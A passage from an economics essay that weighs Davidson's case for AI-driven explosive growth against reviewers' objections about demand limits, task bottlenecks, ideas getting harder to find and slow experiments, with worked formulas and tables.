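Vollrath thought billionaires' spending supported his own case. Jeff Bezos is perhaps 60,000 times as rich as Vollrath, but he certainly doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Most of a billionaire's income goes into investments, and much of the rest buys things that take a lot of work to make, such as a bespoke suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers spin by hand. Vollrath added that the investments are not part of GDP. That is true of buying existing shares, but GDP does include money spent on building a new factory or data centre.

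Imas describes what could happen if nobody invested the money either. On an imaginary island, ten owners of capital each want ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Machines replace all the workers and could produce 10,000 items, but the workers have no income and the owners want only 200. In a numerical version, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5% and GDP falls by 48%. This result depends on owners wanting only a fixed amount and on their savings never funding anything new. Imas considers those conditions too extreme, though he expects weak demand to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

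Davidson was still puzzled, because he thought that if everyone consumed what Bezos consumes, average consumption at today's prices would surely be thousands of times higher. Vollrath answered with an example of 99 ordinary people and one Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of input to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, and each takes two units of input because it is so labour-intensive. Vollrath then supposed that everyone starts to live like Bezos.

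| | Goods consumed | Inputs used | Goods per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 ordinary people and one Bezos | 10,099 | 20,099 | 0.502 |
| 100 people living like Bezos | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.500 |

Davidson was asking about consumption, which rises 99-fold, while Vollrath was asking about productivity, which falls slightly. Davidson's question is the relevant one for explosive growth because GWP measures output, and Vollrath accepted that total consumption would be far higher. But inputs also have to rise about a hundredfold, and people's desire to live like billionaires would not produce that increase.

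Robots might supply what billionaires buy, in which case the loss of productivity would hardly matter. Even if there were a million people for every Bezos, having everyone consume like a billionaire would only halve productivity while raising consumption nearly 10,000-fold. Vollrath's deeper worry is that the "Bezos bundle" can't be made more efficient, because people value it for its inefficiency. If they insist on yarn spun by villagers, robots can't supply it, and there are not enough villagers to supply everyone. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what rich people buy is valuable only because a person made it, and neither man had evidence on that.

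### Armies and health

Demand for military power has no obvious limit, because each country wants more of it than its rivals have. Davidson noted that if weapons were like refrigerators, countries would spend less on them as AI made them cheaper, but countries competing for influence might spend more. Vollrath agreed that demand in this case would support Davidson's argument. Davidson also argues in the report that some governments or groups will always pay for technology that gives them power over others, so spending on machine-made things is unlikely to fall to zero.

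An arms race's effect on growth depends on the share of spending that goes to military equipment. If that share stayed at 10% and the quantity of equipment doubled every year, it would add about seven percentage points to growth. To produce 30% growth on its own, military equipment would need about 38% of spending. An arms race could therefore keep growth well above today's rate, but it would cause explosive growth only if countries devoted a very large part of their economies to it.

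Vollrath conceded more on health. Davidson asked him to imagine robots that mine raw materials and build more robots without human help. They would be no use as priests, and a family with enough robot butlers would not want another. People might therefore stop after building a limited number, or they might build an enormous number to do medical research. Vollrath agreed that he could see people continuing to produce robots for that purpose, saying, "I always want more health, but I won't always want more butlers." He said people will probably always want to be healthier, and may want it even more as life becomes more pleasant.

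Spending patterns are consistent with this. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the same contrast between cars or fridges, which richer households may not want more of, and health care, for which demand rises faster than income. The shift in spending towards health care currently slows growth, because productivity in American hospitals and care homes has risen by only about 0.1% a year since the war. If AI made treatments improve quickly, the same shift would speed up growth. The robots would also add to GWP, as any investment does.

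Vollrath did not say this would bring growth to 30%. But his earlier point, that one family can use only so many robot servants, does not limit how many robots can do research.

### Forty-six years to $4 billion

Another reviewer, Paul Gaggl, worked out how long explosive growth could last before people had as much as anyone could consume. His review is unsigned, but Davidson lists it under his name. For this calculation, he assumed that AI does all the work, that people remain in charge and own everything it makes, and that the only reason to produce more is for people to consume more.

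He took Bill Gates as a guide to the maximum. Gates's net worth had risen by about $4 billion between 2017 and 2018, and Gaggl used this as a rough upper limit on a person's annual consumption. GWP per person was about $23,000 by the measure he chose, so it would have to rise about 174,000-fold:

years needed = ln(174,000) / ln(1.3) ≈ 46

At 2% growth, the same rise would take about 600 years. Population makes little difference. At 30% growth, total output would reach $4 billion per person in less than 50 years with 15 billion people, an estimate of how many the Earth can support, and in about 56 years with 100 billion.

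The $4 billion is a rise in Gates's net worth, which consists of gains on assets and income he did not spend, rather than consumption. His actual consumption was probably far lower. If the true maximum is $40 million a year, a hundredth of Gaggl's figure, the world would reach it in about 28 years. Starting from Davidson's lower figure for average world income, about $10,000, would add only three years. At 30% growth, even a very large error in the limit changes the answer by only a couple of decades.

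Gaggl doubted that explosive growth could last more than a few decades. He asked what the point of further research by AI would be once everyone has all they can consume. His argument limits how long explosive growth could last without making it unlikely to begin.

Davidson replied that better technology could improve people's consumption without using more resources, so growth of 30% might last longer than calculated. Gaggl agreed that there were many reasons it might continue. But he thought people who had enough might come to want something else, such as more variety. Innovation and happiness could then keep rising while GWP per person stayed flat. He noted that this would not matter for another 600 to 800 years at 2% growth, but could matter quite soon at 30%.

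## Tasks that machines cannot do or cannot speed up

Ben Jones doubts that the economy could produce 46 years of growth at 30%, even if people wanted it. Making almost anything requires many different tasks, and he expects the ones that machines do badly to hold back the rest. Before he reviewed Davidson's report, he had developed this argument with Charles Jones, who introduced semi-endogenous growth models, and Philippe Aghion. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, their paper that first circulated in 2017, argues that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

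In his review, Jones illustrates this with a combine harvester. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois used a single machine to harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But such machines made corn so cheap that agriculture, once about half of GDP, is now a couple of percent of it. His other example is Moore's law. Computer chips have improved so quickly that the number of calculations a given amount of money buys has risen by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. People still need electricity, transport across town, window repairs and treatment for broken limbs. Progress in these has been slow, so the Baumol effect gives them a growing share of the economy.

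Vollrath's refrigerator example illustrates a similar shift, but it concerns what people want to buy, while Jones's argument is about what an economy can produce. For example, a hospital with unlimited computing power still needs someone to lift the patients.

### More machines or more automation

Aghion and colleagues divide production into many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines do a share β (beta) of the tasks and workers do the others. The elasticity of substitution σ now measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and the model assumes that it is below 1. If σ = ½, and technology is otherwise constant, output is

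Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. The table shows output with one worker.

| Share of tasks done by machines | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11 | 55 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |

If machines can do only half the tasks, the first few machines help a lot and the next ninety hardly at all, because the worker's half limits production. Automating half of the worker's remaining tasks raises the limit fourfold. The worker can then spend twice as long on each task that is left, and fewer slow tasks hold back the total. (With only one machine, spreading it over more tasks lowers output, so firms would not do it.)

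Output keeps rising in proportion to the number of machines only in the last row, which is why Jones considers complete automation so important. Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below 1, automating a fixed fraction of tasks, however large, does not make growth explode. If σ were exactly 1, automating a large enough fraction of production and research tasks would make it explode.

### How high the ceiling is

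Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the limit for any σ below 1. Suppose today's output is 1. Tasks worth a share s of it start to produce a times as much as today, and the other tasks produce b times as much. Output is then

Y = [s·a^(−1/m) + (1−s)·b^(−1/m)]^(−m), where m = σ/(1−σ)

As a grows without limit, the first term disappears. If the other tasks produce only what they did before, so that b = 1, output cannot rise above

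(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ = ½, the exponent is −1, and production works like a job that takes an hour, half of it on a computer. If the computer's half becomes instantaneous, the job takes 30 minutes, so output at most doubles. The next table gives the ceiling for other values of σ and how long growth of 30% a year would take to reach it.

| Share of output from tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = ½ | σ = ⅔ |
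|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2-fold (8 months) | 1.5-fold (1.5 years) | 2.25-fold (3.1 years) |
| 50% | 1.35-fold (1.1 years) | 2-fold (2.6 years) | 4-fold (5.3 years) |
| 90% | 2.7-fold (3.8 years) | 10-fold (8.8 years) | 100-fold (17.6 years) |
| 99% | 7-fold (7.5 years) | 100-fold (17.6 years) | 10,000-fold (35 years) |

Jones writes that it doesn't take much of a bottleneck to undermine AI's effect on growth. That is clearly true if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, since the 10% of tasks that AI can't speed up would then keep output from tripling. But if σ is ⅔, the same 10% would still allow well over a decade of explosive growth.

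These periods are upper limits, because the slow tasks reduce growth long before output reaches the ceiling. When σ = ⅔, for example, total output can rise at most fourfold. If AI doubles its output every year in its half of the economy, total output grows by 37% in the first year, just under 30% in the second and 13% in the fifth. To keep growth at 30% for five years, AI would have to raise its output 1.8-fold in the first year and about 23-fold in the fifth.

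Davidson argued that output could rise a great deal before the Baumol effect set in, since first-rate cognitive work is scarce today. Jones saw no reason for a delay, because prices fall as soon as quantities rise. The arithmetic supports both of them, since the Baumol effect slows growth from the first year, as Jones says, but output can still rise a great deal before it reaches its ceiling.

### Fifty per cent or fourfold

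The two men also disagreed about the size of that gain. Jones had recently calculated for another paper that if AI did half the tasks in the economy and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that he got a fourfold rise with a standard σ of ⅔.

By the formula above, a 50% gain from half the economy requires a σ of about 0.37, but Jones probably used a different value. He appears to have had in mind *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu 2022), which calls ½ a typical value. At σ = ½, the formula gives a doubling. The choice of σ therefore explains the difference between fourfold and twofold, but not why Jones's figure is even lower.

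Jones was probably counting tasks, whereas the formula uses their share of income. Jones and Liu start with tasks that machines already do. In their example, capital earns 40% of income and a tenth of the automated tasks become infinitely productive, which raises income per person by 6.5%. If machines do half of all tasks but account for only a third of income, making them infinitely productive raises income by exactly 50%. Jones did not give the details of his calculation, so this is a reconstruction.

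Jones and Tonetti's formula also leaves out the work that people could do elsewhere once AI takes over their tasks, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks constant. If all those people moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the ceiling would be higher. The table compares three versions of the question, all with σ = ½.

| Half of all tasks become infinitely productive | Rise in output |
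|---|---|
| Machines already did them and earned a third of income | 1.5-fold |
| They accounted for half of income, and nobody changes jobs | 2-fold |
| People did them, and everyone moves to the other half | 4-fold |

The same model with the same σ can therefore produce both Jones's and Davidson's figures. Davidson was asking about AI that takes over work people do now, so the last two rows are closer to his question. The true figure probably lies between the two, since some accountants could become electricians, but not all of them and not immediately. With Davidson's σ of ⅔, the range would be fourfold to eightfold. Jones's 50% seems too low for this case, but even an eightfold rise would take only eight years at 30% annual growth.

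### More cars, the same journey

Jones adds a second condition. Even if AI could do every task, adding machines would have to produce more of what each task is for, and he doubts that it always would. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but travel is limited by speed, so adding a second car does not get the passenger home any sooner, and adding thousands could cause a traffic jam. He makes a similar point about mending a broken bone and eating a nice meal, and notes that transport, health care and restaurants are all large parts of the economy.

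In the model, a task that more machines cannot speed up limits growth in the same way as one that only people can do. If machines did every task, but adding more machines did not help with tasks worth 10% of output, output could rise at most tenfold at σ = ½, the same limit as if people still did those tasks. Full automation in the ordinary sense is therefore not enough for explosive growth.

Jones's objection is stronger when people want a better version of something than when they want more of it. GDP counts journeys and meals but does not subtract time spent in traffic. If cheap self-driving cars led people to travel more often and have more things delivered, measured output would rise even if no trip were faster. A patient with a broken leg, however, wants it to heal sooner, and ten surgeons would not help. Growth in such cases requires an invention. Jones says that 30% growth would eventually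 require vehicles a thousand times faster, so the question becomes whether AI can speed up research.

### Ways to raise the ceiling

Davidson conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI did only work that needs no new infrastructure, such as law, coding or medical advice. But he did not expect AI to be limited to such work. He suggested that it could learn practical trades from online videos and manuals, then guide human plumbers and factory workers. He took the large pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers as a sign that good guidance could make an average worker much more productive.

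This reply has some force because it concerns the tasks that limit output. In the formula, once AI's own tasks are unlimited, output is proportional to b, the productivity of everything else. If guidance doubled what people achieve in those other tasks, it would double the ceiling and allow another 2.6 years of growth at 30%. Jones answered that the bottleneck returns if doctors or lawyers are still needed for part of the work. He is right that a single doubling would not remove the bottleneck. To sustain growth, AI would have to keep making people more productive at work it cannot do itself.

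Davidson next suggested that AI systems could turn to whatever people still valued. Once people had all the therapy and legal advice they wanted, AI could direct robots on building sites or look for ways to extend life. He asked how much people would pay to live for more than a thousand years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice firms have strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks.

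Those incentives have existed for decades in hospitals and schools, yet productivity there has risen very slowly. Coey's argument therefore requires AI to make research on such tasks more successful as well as more profitable.

Another reply is that growth can continue even if automation is never complete. Jones and Liu compare this to Zeno's paradox, in which a traveller repeatedly covers half of the remaining distance without arriving. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and income can grow for ever. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, this process produces steady growth. The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, but workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because their work is essential and scarce.

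On this account, bottlenecks keep growth steady instead of stopping it, and the growth rate depends on the speed of automation. When σ = ½, each halving of the remaining tasks quadruples the ceiling on output, so 30% growth would require a halving about every five years. It would require one every four years at σ = 0.3 and every eight at σ = ⅔. The stock of machines would also have to grow as fast as output, or there would not be enough of them to do the newly automated work.

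### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, halving about every 40 years. Growth of 30% would therefore require automation to go five to eleven times as fast as it has since 1950.

The estimates of automated tasks are rough. Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this their "heroic measurement". But the results fit the growth figures well. At σ = 0.3, halving the human share of tasks every 40 years should make labour about 2.5% more productive each year, compared with the actual 2.3% they calculate from official data.

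Their history supports Davidson in one respect, because many tasks that only people could do in 1950 no longer hold production back. Total factor productivity in private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. If firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for new tasks, 87% of that growth would not have happened. The same figure supports Jones, since it means better machines add little to productivity growth unless they take over more tasks.

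Computers are an example. A chip today holds 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of income that American businesses pay for the use of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that σ is below 1, because otherwise such a cheap input should have taken a growing share. If computers still did only the tasks they did in the 1970s, however, their share would now be close to zero. Jones and Liu attribute the difference to computers taking on new work, such as search and the control of machinery, which offset most of the effect of falling prices.

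Economists usually estimate σ between capital and labour, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such estimates whose preferred value is 0.3, and two recent studies that find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because a firm can also respond to high wages by automating a task. Davidson's ⅔ is therefore near the top of the range, and his fourfold gain is optimistic if workers do not change jobs. But the estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a third of all work became almost free.

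### When the last tasks matter

Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to the cognitive work that AI seems most likely to take over. They suppose that work a remote worker could do on a computer accounts for half of labour income, or about a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in this work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%.

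Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Charles Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour produces a gain of 19%, and adds that the change would take decades. It describes cognitive labour as half of all economic inputs. For a share that large, the formula gives 19% if σ is only 0.2, but it gives the same result for a third of GDP if σ is 0.3.

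These calculations cover a fixed set of tasks. To see what happens as the set grows, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas, and more ideas lead to more automation. Their first assumption is that machines' productivity at a task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in private business as a whole. Growth then reaches only 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

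In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, so growth passes 30% well before Davidson's deadline of 2100, even though σ is only 0.3. Jones and Tonetti list Trammell and Korinek's survey and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among the works that treat such an explosion as possible, and their own model can also produce one. They disagree with more optimistic forecasters mainly about the date.

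For each speed, they consider three endings: machines eventually do every task, machines do all but a permanent 3% of tasks, or the human share keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. The permanent 3% is enough to bring growth back down to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Under the slower assumption, in which AI continues the historical pattern, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures this century won't show whether the last bottlenecks are permanent.

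Jones and Tonetti suggest that that last 3% might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. People may prefer a human teacher or athlete, but customers who need rewiring mostly want the lights to work, so a capable enough robot would remove that bottleneck.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that in research, computers can invert a matrix extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links like this one. By this reasoning, one would expect modest growth in the early years of AI whether or not an explosion follows.

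His critics mostly dispute how soon that point will come. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes a version of the fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey argues that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data cannot reflect what people have learned about AI in the past three to five years. He proposes treating AI systems as digital workers, whose stock grows through separate investment. Jones and Tonetti's model already lets machines replace workers within each task, so his proposal would mainly change how quickly that happens.

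### How much work AI could do by late 2026

In his review, Ben Jones suggested surveying what people consume to find out which things are essential and hardest to automate at scale. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, provides a small part of that information. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

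Such a large rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with automation that halves the remaining work every 40 years. But a project is a chain of tasks, and one bad step can spoil it. If each project has 20 steps and fails when any step fails, raising an agent's success rate per step from 83% to 96% raises the share of projects it completes from about 2.5% to more than 40%. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore take AI from nearly useless to useful quite suddenly. The economic gains might come late and then quickly for the same reason.

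The index does not measure the share of the economy's work that AI can do. If success on 41.3% of projects did mean that AI could do unlimited amounts of 41.3% of all remote work, output could rise at most about 7% above today's level at σ = 0.3 and 34% at σ = ⅔. On the same assumption, a perfect score would mean that AI could do work accounting for a third of GDP. Even if everyone displaced then moved to the remaining work and was equally productive there, output would rise 1.8-fold at σ = 0.3 and 3.4-fold at σ = ⅔, equivalent to between two and five years of growth at 30%. Explosive growth could last longer only if machines could also do physical work, or if inventions made much of that work unnecessary.

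## Ideas that get harder to find and experiments that take time

AI might help to invent a faster kind of vehicle, which would get people home sooner in a way that more self-driving cars would not. Jones doubts that it would help enough, because he thinks research has its own bottlenecks. There is some historical support for his view. The United States has many times more researchers than in the 1930s, yet its technology improves no faster. If ideas keep getting harder to find, it might take an enormous AI workforce just to stop growth from falling.

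Vollrath accepts that each idea makes the next one harder to find, but he still regards AI in research as the best argument for explosive growth, because AI could multiply much faster than human researchers. The strength of this argument depends on φ, the parameter for how existing technology affects the search for new technology.

### How much harder ideas have become

The best-known estimate comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so the count also reflects money spent on laboratories. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by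 a factor of 41, so technology was growing at a little over half its earlier rate.

In the ideas equation, dA/dt = A^φ·X, research productivity (the growth rate of technology per researcher) is proportional to A^(φ−1). Research productivity fell by about 3.1% for every 1% rise in technology, so φ − 1 is about −3.1 and φ is about −2.1. At that value, each time technology doubles, the economy needs 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

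Computer chips look very different. By the end of the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the transistor count had doubled about 21 times by then, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before, which gives a φ of 0.8.

Ben Jones had already proposed one reason for the general decline in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), which argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but longer study leaves fewer years for research, and specialists need collaborators. American patent records fit this account. Inventors have become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. In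 his review, Vollrath recommended this research to Davidson.

AI might largely escape this burden. Every human researcher starts from nothing, whereas a company can train an AI model once and run many copies. If long training explains much of the decline in research productivity, ideas would get harder to find more slowly for AI than a φ of −2.1 implies. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes a related argument by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues. Many discoveries combine existing ideas, and a large AI model might consider many more ideas at once than the few a human brain can. Neither advantage would help if researchers have used up the easy ideas, and economists can't distinguish these causes using the productivity figures.

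### Other explanations of the same figures

Later work casts doubt on the estimate. Ekerdt and Wu, whose 2024 paper Trammell and Korinek cite, argue that the average researcher has become less able as a larger share of the population has gone into research, so research effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers. After correcting for this, they find that 1% growth in research effort supports about 0.6% growth in technology, almost twice Bloom and colleagues' one third, which implies a φ of about −0.67. Companies that use AI for research could avoid this decline in average ability by copying their most capable model.

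Twice as many researchers may also make less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The data show how much research had to expand to sustain growth, but not whether this was because ideas got harder to find or because each researcher contributes less when more work at once. Some economists hold an extreme version of the second view, in which ideas have not become harder to find at all, but growth is close to a maximum that no number of researchers can exceed. Trammell and Korinek suggest that there could be such a maximum if experiments have to be done one after another. AI could then raise growth to the maximum but no further.

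Competition could also have kept growth steady. An inventor profits from a new process only until a rival invents a better one. If AI made invention much faster, each invention would earn money for less time, and firms would have less reason to fund research. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, automating part of research lowers growth for this reason. Governments could counter this by funding research themselves, as they already do for much of basic science.

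### Vollrath's factor of ten

When research effort grows at a steady rate g, technology eventually grows at g / (1 − φ). The table applies this formula to the estimates above.

| Estimate | φ | Growth of technology if effort grows 20% a year | Growth in effort needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, whole economy | −2.1 | 6.5% | 93% |
| Ekerdt and Wu (equivalent value) | −0.67 | 12% | 50% |
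| Each researcher adds a constant amount | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| Bloom and colleagues, computer chips | 0.8 | 100% | 6% |

Vollrath calculates that productivity growth would rise tenfold if AI grew by 20% a year and the number of human researchers by 2%. This is correct for any φ, but when φ is −2.1, productivity growth rises from 0.65% to 6.5%. He is right that harder ideas need not prevent rapid growth, though 6.5% is far from explosive. The factor of ten also depends on his 2% figure for the growth of human researchers. Bloom and colleagues' measure of American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year, and raising that rate to 20% would increase productivity growth less than fivefold.

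The change would also be gradual. If productivity growth started at 1.4%, the rate that 4.3% growth in research effort supports, it would reach about 4.3% after ten years and 6% after twenty. Output would grow faster than productivity, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If output responds to capital with the usual exponent of one third, it eventually grows 1.5 times as fast as productivity, or nearly 10% a year in this example. For output to grow by 30% a year, research effort would have to grow by 62% a year.

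Recent growth in computing has been faster than that. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, a growth rate of 130% a year.

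Suppose it doubles six more times in five years and all of it goes into research. The world would then have 640 million virtual researchers and 10 million human ones, together 65 times today's research force. At φ = −2.1, technology could improve 3.8-fold before progress slowed to today's rate, enough for about five years of productivity growth at 30% a year. With Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, it could improve about twelvefold, enough for nine or ten years.

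The number of chips could not keep growing at this pace unless output also grew quickly. Spending on all information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American GDP, so it could increase a lot, but not indefinitely. If chip efficiency keeps doubling every 18 months, spending would have to rise by about 45% a year for capacity to grow by 130% a year. If GDP barely grew, spending would go from 2% of GDP to half in about nine years.

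### Who makes the goods

Faster progress could lead to more research by raising economic output, which firms draw on to buy AI researchers. Davidson relies on this feedback in his reply to the objection. The strength of the feedback depends on whether machines also make the goods.

Suppose that AI does all the research but people still make all the goods. Output is Y = A·L, and the number of workers, L, is fixed. If firms spend a constant share of output on AI researchers, their number rises in proportion to A. Replacing X in the ideas equation with c·A, where c is a constant, gives:

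dA/dt = A^φ·c·A

growth rate of A = c·A^φ

Even if AI does all the research, growth accelerates only if φ is above 0, and it fades as technology improves if φ is below 0. Aghion and colleagues use a model of this kind to illustrate what they call search limits. At φ = −2.1, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by more than three quarters. If automation began with growth at 30% a year, the rate would fall to 7% after about five years and to 2% after about 22 years. Population growth would help only a little. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, population growth of 1% a year would support long-run productivity growth of about 0.5% a year with automated research and about 0.33% without it.

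Gaggl had an economy like this in mind when he compared research to catching a large but finite number of fish in a pond. People would still have to make new gadgets such as flying cars, but AI could do the fishing. If it kept catching fish at a high and constant rate, he thought growth would surely exceed 2%, and he saw no reason to rule out 30%. If φ is well below 0, however, AI could not keep up a constant rate for long unless something other than its own discoveries kept increasing the resources for research.

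If machines also make the goods, output is Y = A·K, as in Davidson's exchange with Vollrath. With a share s of output invested and a share δ of the machines wearing out each year,

growth rate of K = s·A − δ

The parameter φ does not appear in this equation. Every improvement in technology makes each machine more productive, which lets the stock of machines grow faster. Some of those machines do research, so technology keeps improving. Growth therefore accelerates for any value of φ, as long as there is something left to discover.

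But φ does affect how long the acceleration takes. If nothing wears out, and technology and machines reinforce each other steadily, the time for growth in the stock of machines to rise from r₀ to r₁ is

time = (2 − φ)·(1/r₀ − 1/r₁)

| φ | From 5% to 30% | From 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 68 years | 14 years |
| −0.67 | 44 years | 9 years |
| 0 | 33 years | 7 years |
| 0.8 | 20 years | 4 years |

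If full automation arrived in 2040 and the machines could at first increase their number by only 5% a year, a φ of −2.1 would delay explosive growth until about 2108, after Davidson's deadline. If they could at first increase it by 15% a year, explosive growth would arrive in the 2050s. The machines' initial productivity therefore matters even more than how hard ideas are to find.

Strictly, growth accelerates at every value of φ only if machines need no input in fixed supply. In the earlier example with fixed land, growth accelerated only if φ was above −9. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, which would lower the threshold to −19 or less.

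Davidson's reply therefore rests on the premise that machines will make the goods as well as do the research. In the Open Philanthropy report, he argues that automating research might lead to this, because working out how to automate a task is itself research. He finds this response the most convincing. Trammell and Korinek similarly say that a burst of research might fade on its own but could become permanent by bringing full automation sooner. But Jones disputes the premise, because he doubts that AI will ever do every task. If he is right about physical work, the evidence that φ is negative becomes a serious obstacle again.

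### A faster loop inside computing

Davidson has another reply, which works even if people continue to make all the goods. The φ that matters most may be the one for the technologies that produce AI researchers. He cites Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.8 for computer hardware, and data from Tamay Besiroglu that imply 0.85 for machine-learning software. Because both are above 0, better chips and software could give the economy more AI researchers, who would improve chips and software even faster. The number of researchers would then grow at an accelerating rate, and progress in other technologies would accelerate too, even with a φ of −2.1.

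Trammell and Korinek add more recent evidence on software from a review by Daniel Eth and Davidson, which found that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly. But Trammell and Korinek caution that the chip industry may have benefited from progress elsewhere, such as in optics and chemistry, which would make its own research look more productive than it is. AI researchers may also need information that only real economic activity produces, such as what workers learn on the job. If the supply of such information grows only as fast as output, φ for the whole economy has to be above 0, as in the case where people make the goods.

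### Physical laws and larger colliders

Jones also mentions that the laws of physics could limit how far an essential task can be improved, in which case that task would eventually limit everything else. Davidson accepts this but thinks the limit may be distant, and he notes that no such task has yet stopped productivity from growing. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, yet productivity has continued to rise because engineers improved other things. It has risen more slowly than before, however, as Jones would expect.

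A ceiling on technology does not necessarily rule out 30% growth. If machines do everything, output can keep growing at s·A − δ after technology stops improving, where s is the share of output invested, A is the level of technology and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. If s is 20% and δ is 5%, 30% growth requires A to be 1.75. The stock of machines could then keep growing at that rate until space or materials ran out.

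Jones's most original point is that thinking cannot replace evidence. He says that infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same points. Scientists can prefer the simplest theory, but nature may not be simple, and surprising new facts have often overturned theories that fitted the old ones. Research therefore alternates between theory and experiment. An AI that needs a larger version of the Large Hadron Collider to decide between its theories will have to wait for one, however quickly it thinks. The existing collider was approved in 1994 and first circulated a beam in 2008.

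A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however good its design. To raise growth from 2% to 30%, a chain of discoveries would have to proceed roughly 15 times as fast. If experiments like this take up more than a fifteenth of the time now, or about 7%, even instantaneous thinking couldn't speed up the chain that much.

The calculation assumes that each discovery has to wait for the one before. But a larger research force can run experiments at the same time if they do not depend on each other's results. Better technology can also make experiments faster, so the maximum growth rate would rise as technology improves. Trammell and Korinek allow for this but say one can only speculate about how quickly the maximum would rise.

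Sometimes AI can predict a result that researchers would otherwise have to measure. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Laboratories had often taken months or years to determine the structure of a single protein. But the system depended on earlier experiments to make later ones unnecessary. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

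Davidson did not respond to the collider example in his exchange with Jones, but his report lists physical experiments among the things that might slow an AI economy. He thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck of this kind would prevent 30% growth, and admitted that he had spent very little time on the question.

### Experiments that run on computers

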